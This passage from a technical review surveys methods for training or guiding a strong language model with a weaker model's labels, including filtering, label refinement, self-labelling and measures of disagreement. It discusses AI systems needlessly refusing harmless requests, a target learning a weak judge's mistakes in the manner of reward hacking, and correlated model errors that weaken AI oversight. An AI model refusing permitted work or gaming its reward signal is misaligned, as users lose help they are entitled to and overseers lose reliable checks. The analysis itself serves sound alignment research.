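None of these studies combines a target known to be aligned, labels from a weaker model, and a measure of safety before and after training. Jeon and colleagues come closest with their harmlessness test, but it is unclear whether their target was aligned before training. Azarbal and colleagues started with aligned models and measured the damage, but their labels didn't come from a weaker model.

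A direct test would be to score an aligned strong model on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look dangerous, train it on a weaker model's labels, and score it again. The test would also need a second copy of the strong model, trained on correct labels for the same requests. If both copies began refusing harmless requests, the cause would probably be the narrow training data. If only the first did, the weaker model's mistakes would be the more likely cause.

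## Filtering, replacing or dropping weak labels

A developer who has only a weaker model's labels doesn't have to train on all of them. The developer can use software to filter out labels that are probably wrong or replace some with the target's own answers, or can drop the guide and have the target label the data. Each option reduces the guide's influence, but something else has to decide which label to use when the guide and the target disagree. Almost all the targets in these experiments were untuned, though one test of filtering used an aligned model.

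### Filtering labels with a trust function

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filter weak labels with a small network that predicts whether each label is correct. The network's input is the guide's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model as it finishes its answer. Earlier research had found that hidden states can indicate whether an answer is right even when the model's stated confidence doesn't. The method works as follows:

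1. The guide answers questions from a source dataset that has correct labels.
2. The small network, called a trust function, learns to predict from the guide's hidden state whether each answer is right.
3. The guide labels a new set of questions that has no correct labels, and the trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software keeps the labels with the highest scores and trains the target on them.

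In the main experiment, the trust function was trained on MMLU exam questions and then filtered labels for five other multiple-choice tests. The guide was an untuned OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, and the largest target was the untuned 13-billion-parameter version. Each kind of training used the same number of labels.

| Test (%) | Guide alone | Target, no training | Target, random weak labels | Target, filtered weak labels | Target, correct labels |
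|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, science | 33.4 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| ARC-Easy, science | 50.1 | 84.5 | 88.9 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| OpenBookQA, science | 33.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| SciQ, science | 60.3 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 90.7 |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 38.5 | 62.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| Average | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Although the guide was much weaker than the target on every test, even a random selection of its labels raised the target's average score slightly. But the same kind of labels interfered on OpenBookQA, where they cut the score by 11.2 points.

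Filtering raised the average almost to the level reached with correct labels. However, about four-fifths of its advantage over random weak labels came from OpenBookQA, and there is reason to doubt that result. The trust function's AUC is the probability that it scores a correct label above a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 1.000 on OpenBookQA and at least 0.996 on both ARC tests, but 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA.

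Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the strong results to the size of MMLU's training set, about 100,000 questions. But that set includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may already have learned which of the guide's answers to those questions were right. If so, SciQ and SocialIQA are better evidence of how filtering works on new questions. Filtering beat random selection by only 1.7 points on SciQ and 1.1 points on SocialIQA.

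The method also needs correct labels from a task similar to the one being filtered. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of only 0.56 when filtering multiple-choice answers, compared with 0.92 for one trained on MMLU. A trust function trained on exam questions might therefore be of little use for filtering refusals.

### How many labels to keep

In the multiple-choice tests, the number of labels kept was the number the guide had got right, up to 2,000. Counting those requires correct labels for the new questions, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore propose choosing a cutoff with a small labeled sample. For any cutoff that keeps n labels from the sample, they calculate an upper limit on the true error rate:

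limit = share of the n labels that are wrong + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The limit holds with probability 1 − δ for a cutoff chosen in advance. The method then uses the lowest cutoff whose limit does not exceed the acceptable error rate.

On chess, they allowed an error rate of up to 10%, set δ to 0.1 and used a sample of 3,000 puzzles. The cutoff kept about 470 of them. The square root is then 0.05, so at most about 5% of the kept labels in the sample could be wrong. On a larger set of puzzles, the cutoff kept 16%, with an error rate below 10%.

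Trying thousands of cutoffs increases the chance that one passes by luck. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected for this, no cutoff passed. The procedure worked in this experiment, but without the guarantee that the formula seems to provide.

### Filtering labels for an aligned target

One experiment comes close to the direct test described as missing in the previous section. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already aligned, on answers from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model. They trained the trust function on school mathematics problems, then used it to select 500 of Gemma's answers to about 7,500 harder problems. Gemma was only 2.2 points weaker than Llama on the final test.

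| Training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score on 500 mathematics problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8 |
| Random weak labels | 43.0 |
| Labels to which the guide gave the highest probability | 41.3 |
| Labels with the highest confidence stated by the guide | 44.2 |
| Labels selected by the trust function | 51.1 |
| Correct labels | 51.7 |

Random weak labels lowered the aligned target's score by 2.8 points, or about 14 problems. A loss that small could be due to chance, but both ways of selecting labels by the guide's confidence also lowered the score. The trust function did much better, so the same guide could help or harm the target depending on which labels the software kept. The experiment measured mathematical ability, not safety, so it doesn't show whether the training changed which requests the model refused.

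The trust function selects labels without any input from the target, so it can keep a wrong label on a question that the target would have answered correctly. It also tends to keep labels for easy questions, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues found with chess puzzles. A filter for safety labels might keep clear cases and drop questions such as how to kill a Python process. The target would then not be trained on the guide's answer to that question, but it could still pick up a general tendency to refuse.

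### Using the target's answer when it probably knows

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace some of the guide's labels with the target's own answers. They train the target to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, they use the target's answer as the training label. Otherwise they use the guide's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

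One experiment trained an untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. On science questions, the selective method raised Qwen's accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 77.9% when it learned from every weak label. On two reading tests, the improvement was about 3 points. Qwen still scored 10 to 21 points lower than when it was trained on correct labels. Its accuracy before training isn't reported, so these results don't show whether the weak labels had harmed the model.

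The confidence term from the previous section also favors the target's predictions, but it does so even when the target is guessing. On one reading test, the target scored 62.2% with that term and 68.6% with the selective method, while its guide scored 64.9%. The improvement depends on correct answers from other datasets, which are used to train the target to identify when its own answers are reliable. With an aligned target, a developer would also need examples of justified and needless refusals.

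### Why training on weak comparisons failed

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when a model is trained on unreliable example answers and then on unreliable comparisons. A small model wrote the example answers, and a second version of it judged which of two responses was better. The models trained on this data started out untuned and had 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

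After learning from the small model's answers, the targets did better than the small model but worse than they would have with correct answers. Ye and colleagues then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO brought little or no improvement. When a 2-billion-parameter model guided a 7-billion-parameter one on school mathematics, accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four.

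DPO improved the target when a judge with access to the correct answers made the comparisons, so the small model's mistaken choices were at least partly responsible for DPO's failure when that model was the judge. No setting of the KL penalty solved the problem. A light penalty let the target learn the judge's mistakes, much as in the reward hacking described earlier, while a heavy one kept it from changing enough to unlearn the errors in the example answers.

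Ye and colleagues also tried three versions of DPO designed for noisy comparisons. The best scored 35.3% after four rounds. The researchers suspect these methods work better with random errors than with a small model's errors, which follow patterns.

### Replacing labels with the target's answers

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the weak comparisons to improve the example answers instead of adjusting the model directly:

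1. The software splits the example answers into two halves and trains a copy of the target on each half.
2. Each copy answers the questions from the half it didn't see, because a model tends to repeat mistakes from its own training examples.
3. The weak judge compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. The software replaces existing answers where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
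5. It trains the untuned target from scratch on the revised dataset, and the process repeats.

On the same mathematics test, accuracy was 36.5% after one round, peaked at 38.5% after three and fell to 37.9% after four. The method also beat DPO in the other three settings, which were mathematics with a 70-billion-parameter target, writing database queries, and following instructions safely.

Ye and colleagues write that the dataset should improve as long as the judge chooses the better answer more than half the time. That is true if the new answers are at least as accurate as the existing ones, but not always otherwise. Let p be the share of existing answers that are right, q the share of new ones that are right, and a the judge's accuracy when only one of the two is right. If the mistakes are independent and there is no limit on replacements, the share of right answers in the dataset changes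 by

a · (1 − p) · q − (1 − a) · p · (1 − q)

Suppose that 30% of the existing answers and 40% of the new ones are right, and that the judge is right 70% of the time. The share of right answers rises from 30% to 44%. But if 80% of the existing answers and 60% of the new ones are right, the same judge lowers the share from 80% to 79%. Refinement therefore works best when the dataset has many mistakes and the target model can do better.

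The judge is still necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without any comparisons, performance fell on every task. They suggest the decline may have come from training a model on its own unfiltered output. With comparisons, the target can propose a correction, but the weak judge chooses which answer to keep. This can work because recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one.

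The safety result is hard to interpret because a single win rate covers both ordinary questions and unsafe requests. It doesn't show whether the target became more helpful, refused more unsafe requests, or both. The training data contained 9,500 ordinary instructions and 500 safety-related ones, and the final test contained 300 ordinary questions and 278 unsafe requests. GPT-4o compared the target's responses with reference answers, which for the unsafe requests were simple refusals. Ye and colleagues also balanced refusals and answers in the judge's training data to avoid biasing it, since a judge that favored refusals could reject good answers from the target and keep the guide's needless refusals.

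A repeat of the experiment used people under time pressure in place of the small models. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a random forest, which is a machine learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps. The comparison step replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. Refinement kept improving the untuned 70-billion-parameter target over two rounds and did better than DPO. The repeat left out unsafe requests, so it tested helpfulness but not safety.

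A developer using refinement on an aligned model would have to change the last step, because training from an untuned model each time would discard the earlier alignment.

### Dropping the guide and looking for consistent labels

If the target already understands a task better than its guide, it may not need the guide's labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which an untuned model labels its own training data. It searches for the labels D that maximize

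U(D) = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labeled examples) − I(D)

Here x_i is an example and y_i is its label. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true, so one claim from each pair must be labeled true. Labeling the honesty claim true makes the same label for the correct-code claim more predictable to the model, so this pair of labels scores higher than labeling the honesty and cheating claims true.

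Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labeled, and asks the model for the most likely label given the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by trying the allowed combinations and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if U(D) rises. If the score falls by d, it still accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks over time.

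Accepting some worse labels early helps the search escape a bad start. With Wen and colleagues' settings, ICM would accept a change that lowers the score by 2 about 82% of the time at the first step and 21% at the thousandth.

### Results with the model's own labels

Wen and colleagues trained untuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources. They used the 8-billion-parameter version to judge mathematics solutions and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks.

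| Accuracy after training (%) | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is an answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

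The ICM labels worked almost as well as correct labels on the first three tasks, which test ability. They worked better than labels from individual crowd workers on the last task, which is about preferences. The accuracy scores for that task are based on the majority vote of four people.

Models trained with ICM also beat aligned chat models by a large margin on the mathematics, TruthfulQA and preference tasks. Wen and colleagues used the chat models only for comparison and didn't train them on ICM labels. The chat models also answered without examples, while the ICM-trained models had learned from at least 2,000 examples in the same format. The gap therefore doesn't show that ICM can replace alignment training.

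ICM's success doesn't depend only on how many labels are right. When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with random ones of the same accuracy, the model did worse. Perhaps ICM's mistakes do less harm because they reflect what the model had already learned. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern for opinions in different countries. ICM labels used as examples in the prompt gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for correct labels. The gains varied by country, and for Brazil the model did worse than with no examples.

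In their most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant from the untuned version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train the assistant. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained using high-quality human labels. The ICM version scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The safety score doesn't show how often either assistant refused harmless requests.

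The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model was still more accurate on average when trained on 5,000 good human labels than on 5,000 ICM labels. With the human labels, it reached 66% accuracy on two of the hardest test sets, where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. ICM can only draw out judgments that a model is already able to make.

### When consistent labels are wrong

Wen and colleagues demonstrated the main limit of ICM with a task it couldn't solve. They built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to choose the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM can recover only salient concepts, meaning those the model readily associates with the task. An organization's own rules about what to refuse may not be salient.

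ICM could also settle on the wrong concept. Suppose that a model labels 100 questions as harmful or harmless. If it labels them by whether they contain violent words, it assigns each label a probability of 0.95 given the others. If it labels them by actual harm, the probability is 0.85. The log probabilities sum to −5.1 and −16.3, so ICM gives a higher score to the labels based on wording, even if they are wrong for every question about how to kill a computer process. The rule against contradictions doesn't help, because different questions can have the same label.

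*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) replies to a broader version of this objection. It argues that most sets of labels that are consistent but false score poorly because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining. That is a good answer for conspiracy theories, but it works less well for labels that follow a question's wording, because wording is a real feature that the model learns to detect in pretraining.

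Tests of a simpler method suggest that the problem is real. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had an untuned Llama model label examples repeatedly, using its previous labels as a reference. When they asked it whether political statements were factually correct, its labels matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. They didn't test ICM, but an earlier comparison found that the simpler method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

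They also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people are most likely to use these methods when they have no correct labels to check against. If alignment training has taught the target to refuse harmless questions, the labels it produces under ICM may also consistently mark those refusals as correct, and there is no guide to provide other labels for comparison.

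## Detecting conflict between guide and target

A guide gives the developer a second set of predictions to compare with the target's. When the two sets disagree, the developer needs to know how far they differ, whether the difference changes the response, and which model is wrong. Developers often try to judge all three from a single number, which is usually informative about only one.

### Measuring how far two predictions differ

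The KL divergence D(P‖Q) can compare the target's next-token distribution P with the guide's distribution Q, provided that both cover the same vocabulary. Its value depends on which model comes first, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · D(P‖M) + ½ · D(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the guide's and target's token distributions is the same in either direction and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Suppose the target gives two tokens 0.5 each, while the guide gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The KL divergence is 2.76 nats with the target first and 0.69 with the guide first, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 either way.

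Neither formula accounts for what the tokens mean. Suppose the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the guide gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence is 0.83 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.19 nats, whatever the tokens are. If they are "Sure" and "Certainly", the user gets much the same answer from either model. If one token begins an answer and the other begins a refusal, the models differ on whether to help.

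A developer can learn more by checking which tokens produce the divergence. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how a model's predictions change when the prompt includes information about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the divergence, most of which began meaningful words. But that experiment compared one model with itself, and two different models would probably also diverge on style.

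The normal level of divergence also varies within a response. *AdaCAD* (2024) compared Llama-3-70B's predictions with and without a source document and found that divergence was usually low over the first few tokens of a summary and rose later. A threshold based on summaries might therefore work poorly for refusals, because the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses.

### Testing whether a difference matters

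Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, tested directly whether differences between a small and a large model change the response. They used two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters:

1. The large model writes a response.
2. The small model predicts each token of that response from the text before it.
3. Wherever the two models choose different tokens, the large model finishes the sentence twice, once from each token.
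4. A third model judges whether the two sentences differ in meaning or only in wording.

Across 7.6 million tokens, the two models chose different tokens 10.8% of the time, but the difference changed the meaning at only 4.9% of all tokens. Choosing "Let's" instead of "Let us", for example, led to the same reasoning. Differences that changed the meaning occurred at 2.8% of tokens for mathematics and 9.7% for general questions. Even these low rates add up over a long response, and the models gave different final answers to 45% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition.

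This test would separate the two cases in the invented example. Continuing from "Sure" and "Certainly" should give similar sentences, while continuing from "To" and "Sorry" should give an answer and a refusal. The test is too slow to run during a conversation, but a developer could use it on a sample of responses. It also stops at the end of the sentence, so it can miss a difference that appears later.

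The test doesn't determine which model is right. Fu and colleagues treated the large model's reasoning as the standard, which was reasonable because the small model was much weaker at mathematics. The large model was already tuned, but nothing was steering it. A developer who wants a safety guide to correct the target can't assume that the target is right.

Guidance methods that rely on uncertainty do not check for conflict between guide and target. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) points out that Nudging and BlendIn treat tokens that carry content the same as tokens that only structure the text. A general-purpose guide can then override what a specialized target has learned about its subject. The targets in that paper had specialist training but lacked reliable alignment, so the concern is lost expertise rather than lost safety.

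### Finding out which model is wrong

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, studied a similar conflict, between what a model has learned and a document in its prompt. They distinguish signals that measure the size of a disagreement from signals that also suggest which side to trust. They measure the size with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, divided by ln 2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. To judge which side to trust, they compare the model's highest token probability with and without the document, and favor the more confident prediction.

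In the invented example, both models give their favorite token a probability of 0.8, so this comparison can't separate them. Its results in practice were also modest. When the document was wrong and the model had known the right answer, existing methods produced that answer less than 6% of the time. The new method did so 16% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. This experiment had no guide model, but it shows that software relying on relative confidence can still lose much of a model's correct knowledge.

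The signals from earlier sections miss different kinds of conflict. The table compares the top-token probability used by Fei et al., the match ratio of Wang et al., the intervention rate studied by Gan et al., and the trust score of Uzunoğlu et al.

| Signal | What it needs | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's top-token probability | The target's probabilities | Before each token | Confident mistakes by the target; anything about the guide's reliability |
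| Match ratio | Tokens drafted by the guide and checked against the mixture | After each block of tokens | Whether a mismatch comes from danger, style or lack of skill |
| Intervention rate | Guided responses to a sample of questions | After those responses are complete | Which interventions did harm |
| Hidden-state trust score | The guide's internal state, and correct labels for a similar task | After the guide answers, before training | Whether the target would have been right anyway |
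| Divergence | Both models' probabilities over the same tokens | At every token | Whether the difference changes the response; which model is right |

The trust score is the only signal that estimates whether an answer is correct, and the only one that requires correct labels. The other signals need fewer resources because they don't estimate correctness.

### How far to trust a small model's confidence

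Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, may not show whether to trust the guide in a conflict. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it and another measure of confidence on models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 tests, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether the answers were right or wrong.

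Semantic entropy measures disagreement between complete answers. The model answers the same question five times, and software groups the answers by meaning. If q_c is the share of answers in group c, then

H = −Σ q_c · log₂ q_c

For one question, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared certain of every token, but its five answers were D, A, B, D and C. The semantic entropy of these answers was 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32. The software passed the question to a 3-billion-parameter model, which correctly answered B.

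Passing uncertain questions to the larger model in this way was the most accurate of seven approaches in 13 of the 35 tests, while the small model's ordinary answer was the most accurate in 11. The larger model answered these questions without guidance, so the experiment didn't test interference.

The two findings are hard to reconcile, because a model that gives "D" a probability above 0.999 should produce "D" nearly every time, not four different letters in five attempts. The near-zero token entropy may partly reflect how Mudgal measured it. The tests were also small, with 20 to 50 questions each. Some models scored between 0% and 10% on a test with two options, where guessing would give 50%. Those models were evidently failing to produce usable answers, so part of the gain may have come from the larger model's better formatting.

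If small models do tend to be highly confident in every token, BlendIn's rule of favoring the more confident model will often favor the guide even when its predictions are unreliable.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't always reveal when it is guessing either. Gemma-3-1B gave the same wrong answers each time, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero. Its small size may not be the reason. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters and found that even the smallest untuned ones were well calibrated when confidence was measured by how often they repeated an answer. Training after pretraining could disrupt this calibration, usually by making models overconfident. Guides and aligned targets have normally both had such training, so neither model's confidence is a safe way to settle a disagreement unless it has been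 tested on the task.

### When agreement is false comfort

All of these ways to detect conflict rely on the two models making different mistakes, because otherwise their agreement is not reassuring. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those with no known connection.

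An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the guide and the target each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 65% of the questions, and only 2% of their shared answers are wrong. Now suppose their mistakes tend to fall on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 14% of all questions and pick the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They then agree more often, on 82% of the questions, but about 10% of their shared answers are wrong.

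Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. In the example it is 0.65, so κ is 0 if the mistakes are independent and about 0.49 if they overlap. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of their final choices. KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not correct for expected agreement, so two accurate models can have a low divergence simply because both are usually right.

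Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were, and this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. A guide much weaker than its target may therefore share fewer of the target's mistakes than another strong model would, though it also makes more mistakes of its own.

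For the same reason, a majority vote among models can fail. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

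Shared mistakes would also hide over-refusal. If the guide and the target both learned to treat "how can I kill" as a trigger, both will refuse the Python question. The divergence will be low and the match ratio high, so neither measure will reveal the error.

Su, Zhang and He (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding*, treat agreement between the models as a warning when both are uncertain. If at least four of their five most likely tokens are then the same, the method rejects the small model's token and the target chooses another. The main target was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already aligned. The small model, the 7-billion-parameter version, was clearly weaker on the six tests of mathematics and science.

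| Average accuracy on six tests | % |
|---|---|
| 7B model alone | 40.4 |
| 32B target alone | 49.4 |
| Ordinary speculative decoding | 48.6 |
| Rejecting uncertain agreement | 52.9 |

The gain is encouraging but uncertain. Ordinary speculative decoding should have reproduced the target's answers, but it scored 3.5 points higher than the target on one science test. Differences of a few points can therefore arise by chance. A method that intervened at the target's uncertain tokens without using a small model averaged 51.5%, so agreement between the models may explain only part of the improvement. The tests didn't include refusals.

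Disagreement between guide and target can also be useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' labels, and the larger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes beforehand. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. The smaller models had already been trained on each task and scored 79.2% on average, against 75.1% for the larger ones, so the guides weren't weaker on this measure. The larger models were probably not aligned, since Goel and colleagues call them base models.

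### Learning which model to trust

Instead of choosing a signal and a threshold by hand, a developer can train a model to decide. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FUSIONROUTE*, trained a router that works alongside three specialist models, for mathematics, programming and following instructions. For each token:

1. The router reads the text so far and gives each specialist a weight.
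2. The software selects the specialist with the highest weight.
3. It adds the router's own log probabilities to that specialist's, and picks the token with the highest total.

The router first learned from example answers which specialist to select. This stage used only tokens on which the specialists disagreed, because the others don't show which specialist to select. The router then learned from pairs of better and worse responses how to adjust the selected specialist's predictions, with larger adjustments where the specialist did badly.

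| Average over five tests (%) | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Reward model chooses among full responses | 46.6 | 40.8 |
| Router selects a specialist but adds nothing | 52.2 | 38.4 |
| One model with similar training, no specialists | 53.6 | 39.4 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the router's own contribution rather than from selecting a specialist. That contribution can help when every specialist would choose badly. Xiong and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions about what a router can observe, a router that only selects specialists can't guarantee a near-optimal response, even if the right sequence of selections would produce one.

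The router's contribution can also interfere with the specialists. FusionRoute scored below the best specialist in seven of ten comparisons, tied in two and won one, although Xiong and colleagues write that it matches or exceeds the specialists on the tests where they are strongest. On school mathematics, the Llama mathematics specialist scored 86% alone and the combination scored 82%. Each loss is small enough to be due to chance, but together they suggest mild interference.

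FusionRoute's router started as a copy of the instruction specialist and was the same size as the models it adjusted, so it isn't a case of a weaker guide. The Llama specialists came from an already aligned model, but none of the tests measured safety. The method also needed about 300,000 example answers and 100,000 preference pairs. To learn when a safety guide is wrong, a router would need examples of both justified and needless refusals, and it would copy any bias in those examples.

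### A test for interference

No signal replaces a direct comparison of the target with and without its guide. A developer can test a particular pair as follows:

1. **Choose tasks that the target already handles.** These should include ordinary work, such as mathematics, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as the safe questions in XSTest. Truly harmful requests belong in a separate group, so that better refusals there can't hide needless ones elsewhere.
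2. **Run the target alone, twice.** Jiang and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model answers three versions of the question correctly. A similar rule can identify what the target reliably gets right. The second run shows how many answers change without any guidance.
3. **Run the guide alone.** Its score shows whether it is really weaker on each task, and its individual answers show where it disagrees with the target.
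4. **Run the two together.** The prompts and the method of choosing tokens should be the same as for the target alone. A further run with the guidance strength at zero can reveal changes caused by the software.
5. **Compare the answers question by question.** The table in the first section shows how to read each combination of results.

If a model grades the answers, it shouldn't be closely related to either the guide or the target. Goel and colleagues found that judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model above Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. People should also check a sample of the refusals, including partial ones.

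Suppose the target answers 240 of 250 harmless questions alone and 228 with the guide. With the guide, it stops answering 14 questions and starts answering 2 others. If the guide had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. This calculation, called McNemar's test, uses only the questions whose outcome changed, so it detects interference better than comparing the two totals.

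A small test can miss harm caused by the guide, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the guide is harmless. For this reason, Kadadekar also tested for equivalence in the speculative decoding experiments described earlier, which requires the data to rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. In the other two, the scores were identical and at the top of the scale, where the test's formula breaks down.

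A margin that narrow requires a fairly large test. If guidance changes the outcome on one question in ten, with equal gains and losses, the uncertainty on a 250-question test is about 3.3 points either way. The pair would then fail the equivalence test even though its score hadn't changed, and the developer would need more than 300 questions to have a chance of passing.

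## When the guide should give way

Testing a pair of models shows how often guidance spoils good answers, but the software still needs a rule for handling disagreements during use, when nobody knows the right answer. A sensible rule is to follow whichever model is more likely to be right when they disagree, after allowing for how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### The rule on two-option questions

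Suppose that every question has two possible answers, that the target is right 90% of the time and the guide 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- The target is right and the guide wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions.
- The target is wrong and the guide right on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of questions.

The models therefore disagree on 34% of questions, and the target is right on 79% of those (27/34). If the models tend to make the same mistakes, as language models often do, that share is even higher. With no other information, the guide should give way whenever the two disagree.

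The guide can still help if the software can recognize inputs on which the target is weak. Suppose the target is right only 40% of the time on an identifiable tenth of inputs, such as responses whose opening words an attacker has written, and the guide is still right 70% of the time there. Following the guide on that tenth alone raises overall accuracy from 90% to 93%. The software doesn't have to recognize these inputs perfectly. Using the guide on one of them raises the chance of a right answer by 30 points, while using it on any other input lowers the chance by about 26. Overall accuracy therefore improves if more than 46% of the inputs given to the guide belong to the weak tenth.

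Costs enter as follows. If t is the probability that the target is right in a disagreement, following the guide is better when

(1 − t) · cost of wrongly following the target > t · cost of wrongly following the guide

When t is 79%, the guide should override the target only if wrongly following the target is at least about 3.9 times as harmful as wrongly following the guide.

A harmful answer may well be much worse than a needless refusal, but harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful. The target refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones. The guide refuses 99% of the harmful requests, but also 30% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent within each group, the guide would refuse about 292 of the requests that the target answers, and only one of those is harmful. Following the guide every time makes sense only if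 a harmful answer is nearly 300 times as bad as a needless refusal. If half the requests were harmful, which might be true of traffic that a filter has already flagged, a harmful answer would need to be only about 3 times as bad. It could therefore be right for the same guide to override the target on flagged requests and give way on ordinary ones.

### The case for deferring to the target

The argument that a weaker guide should always give way to an aligned target needs four premises:

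1. The target is more capable than the guide.
2. More capable models are better aligned.
3. The target's advantage holds on the inputs where the two disagree.
4. Wrongly following the target costs about as much as wrongly following the guide.

The claim about capability is usually true of general tests, but it can fail on the task in question. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges of other models' answers. Phi-4 was the best at marking answers right or wrong but came ninth at rating conversations, where Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same size with extra reasoning training, came first. If rankings can differ this much between two kinds of judging, a target's lead in mathematics is weak evidence about its judgment of refusals.

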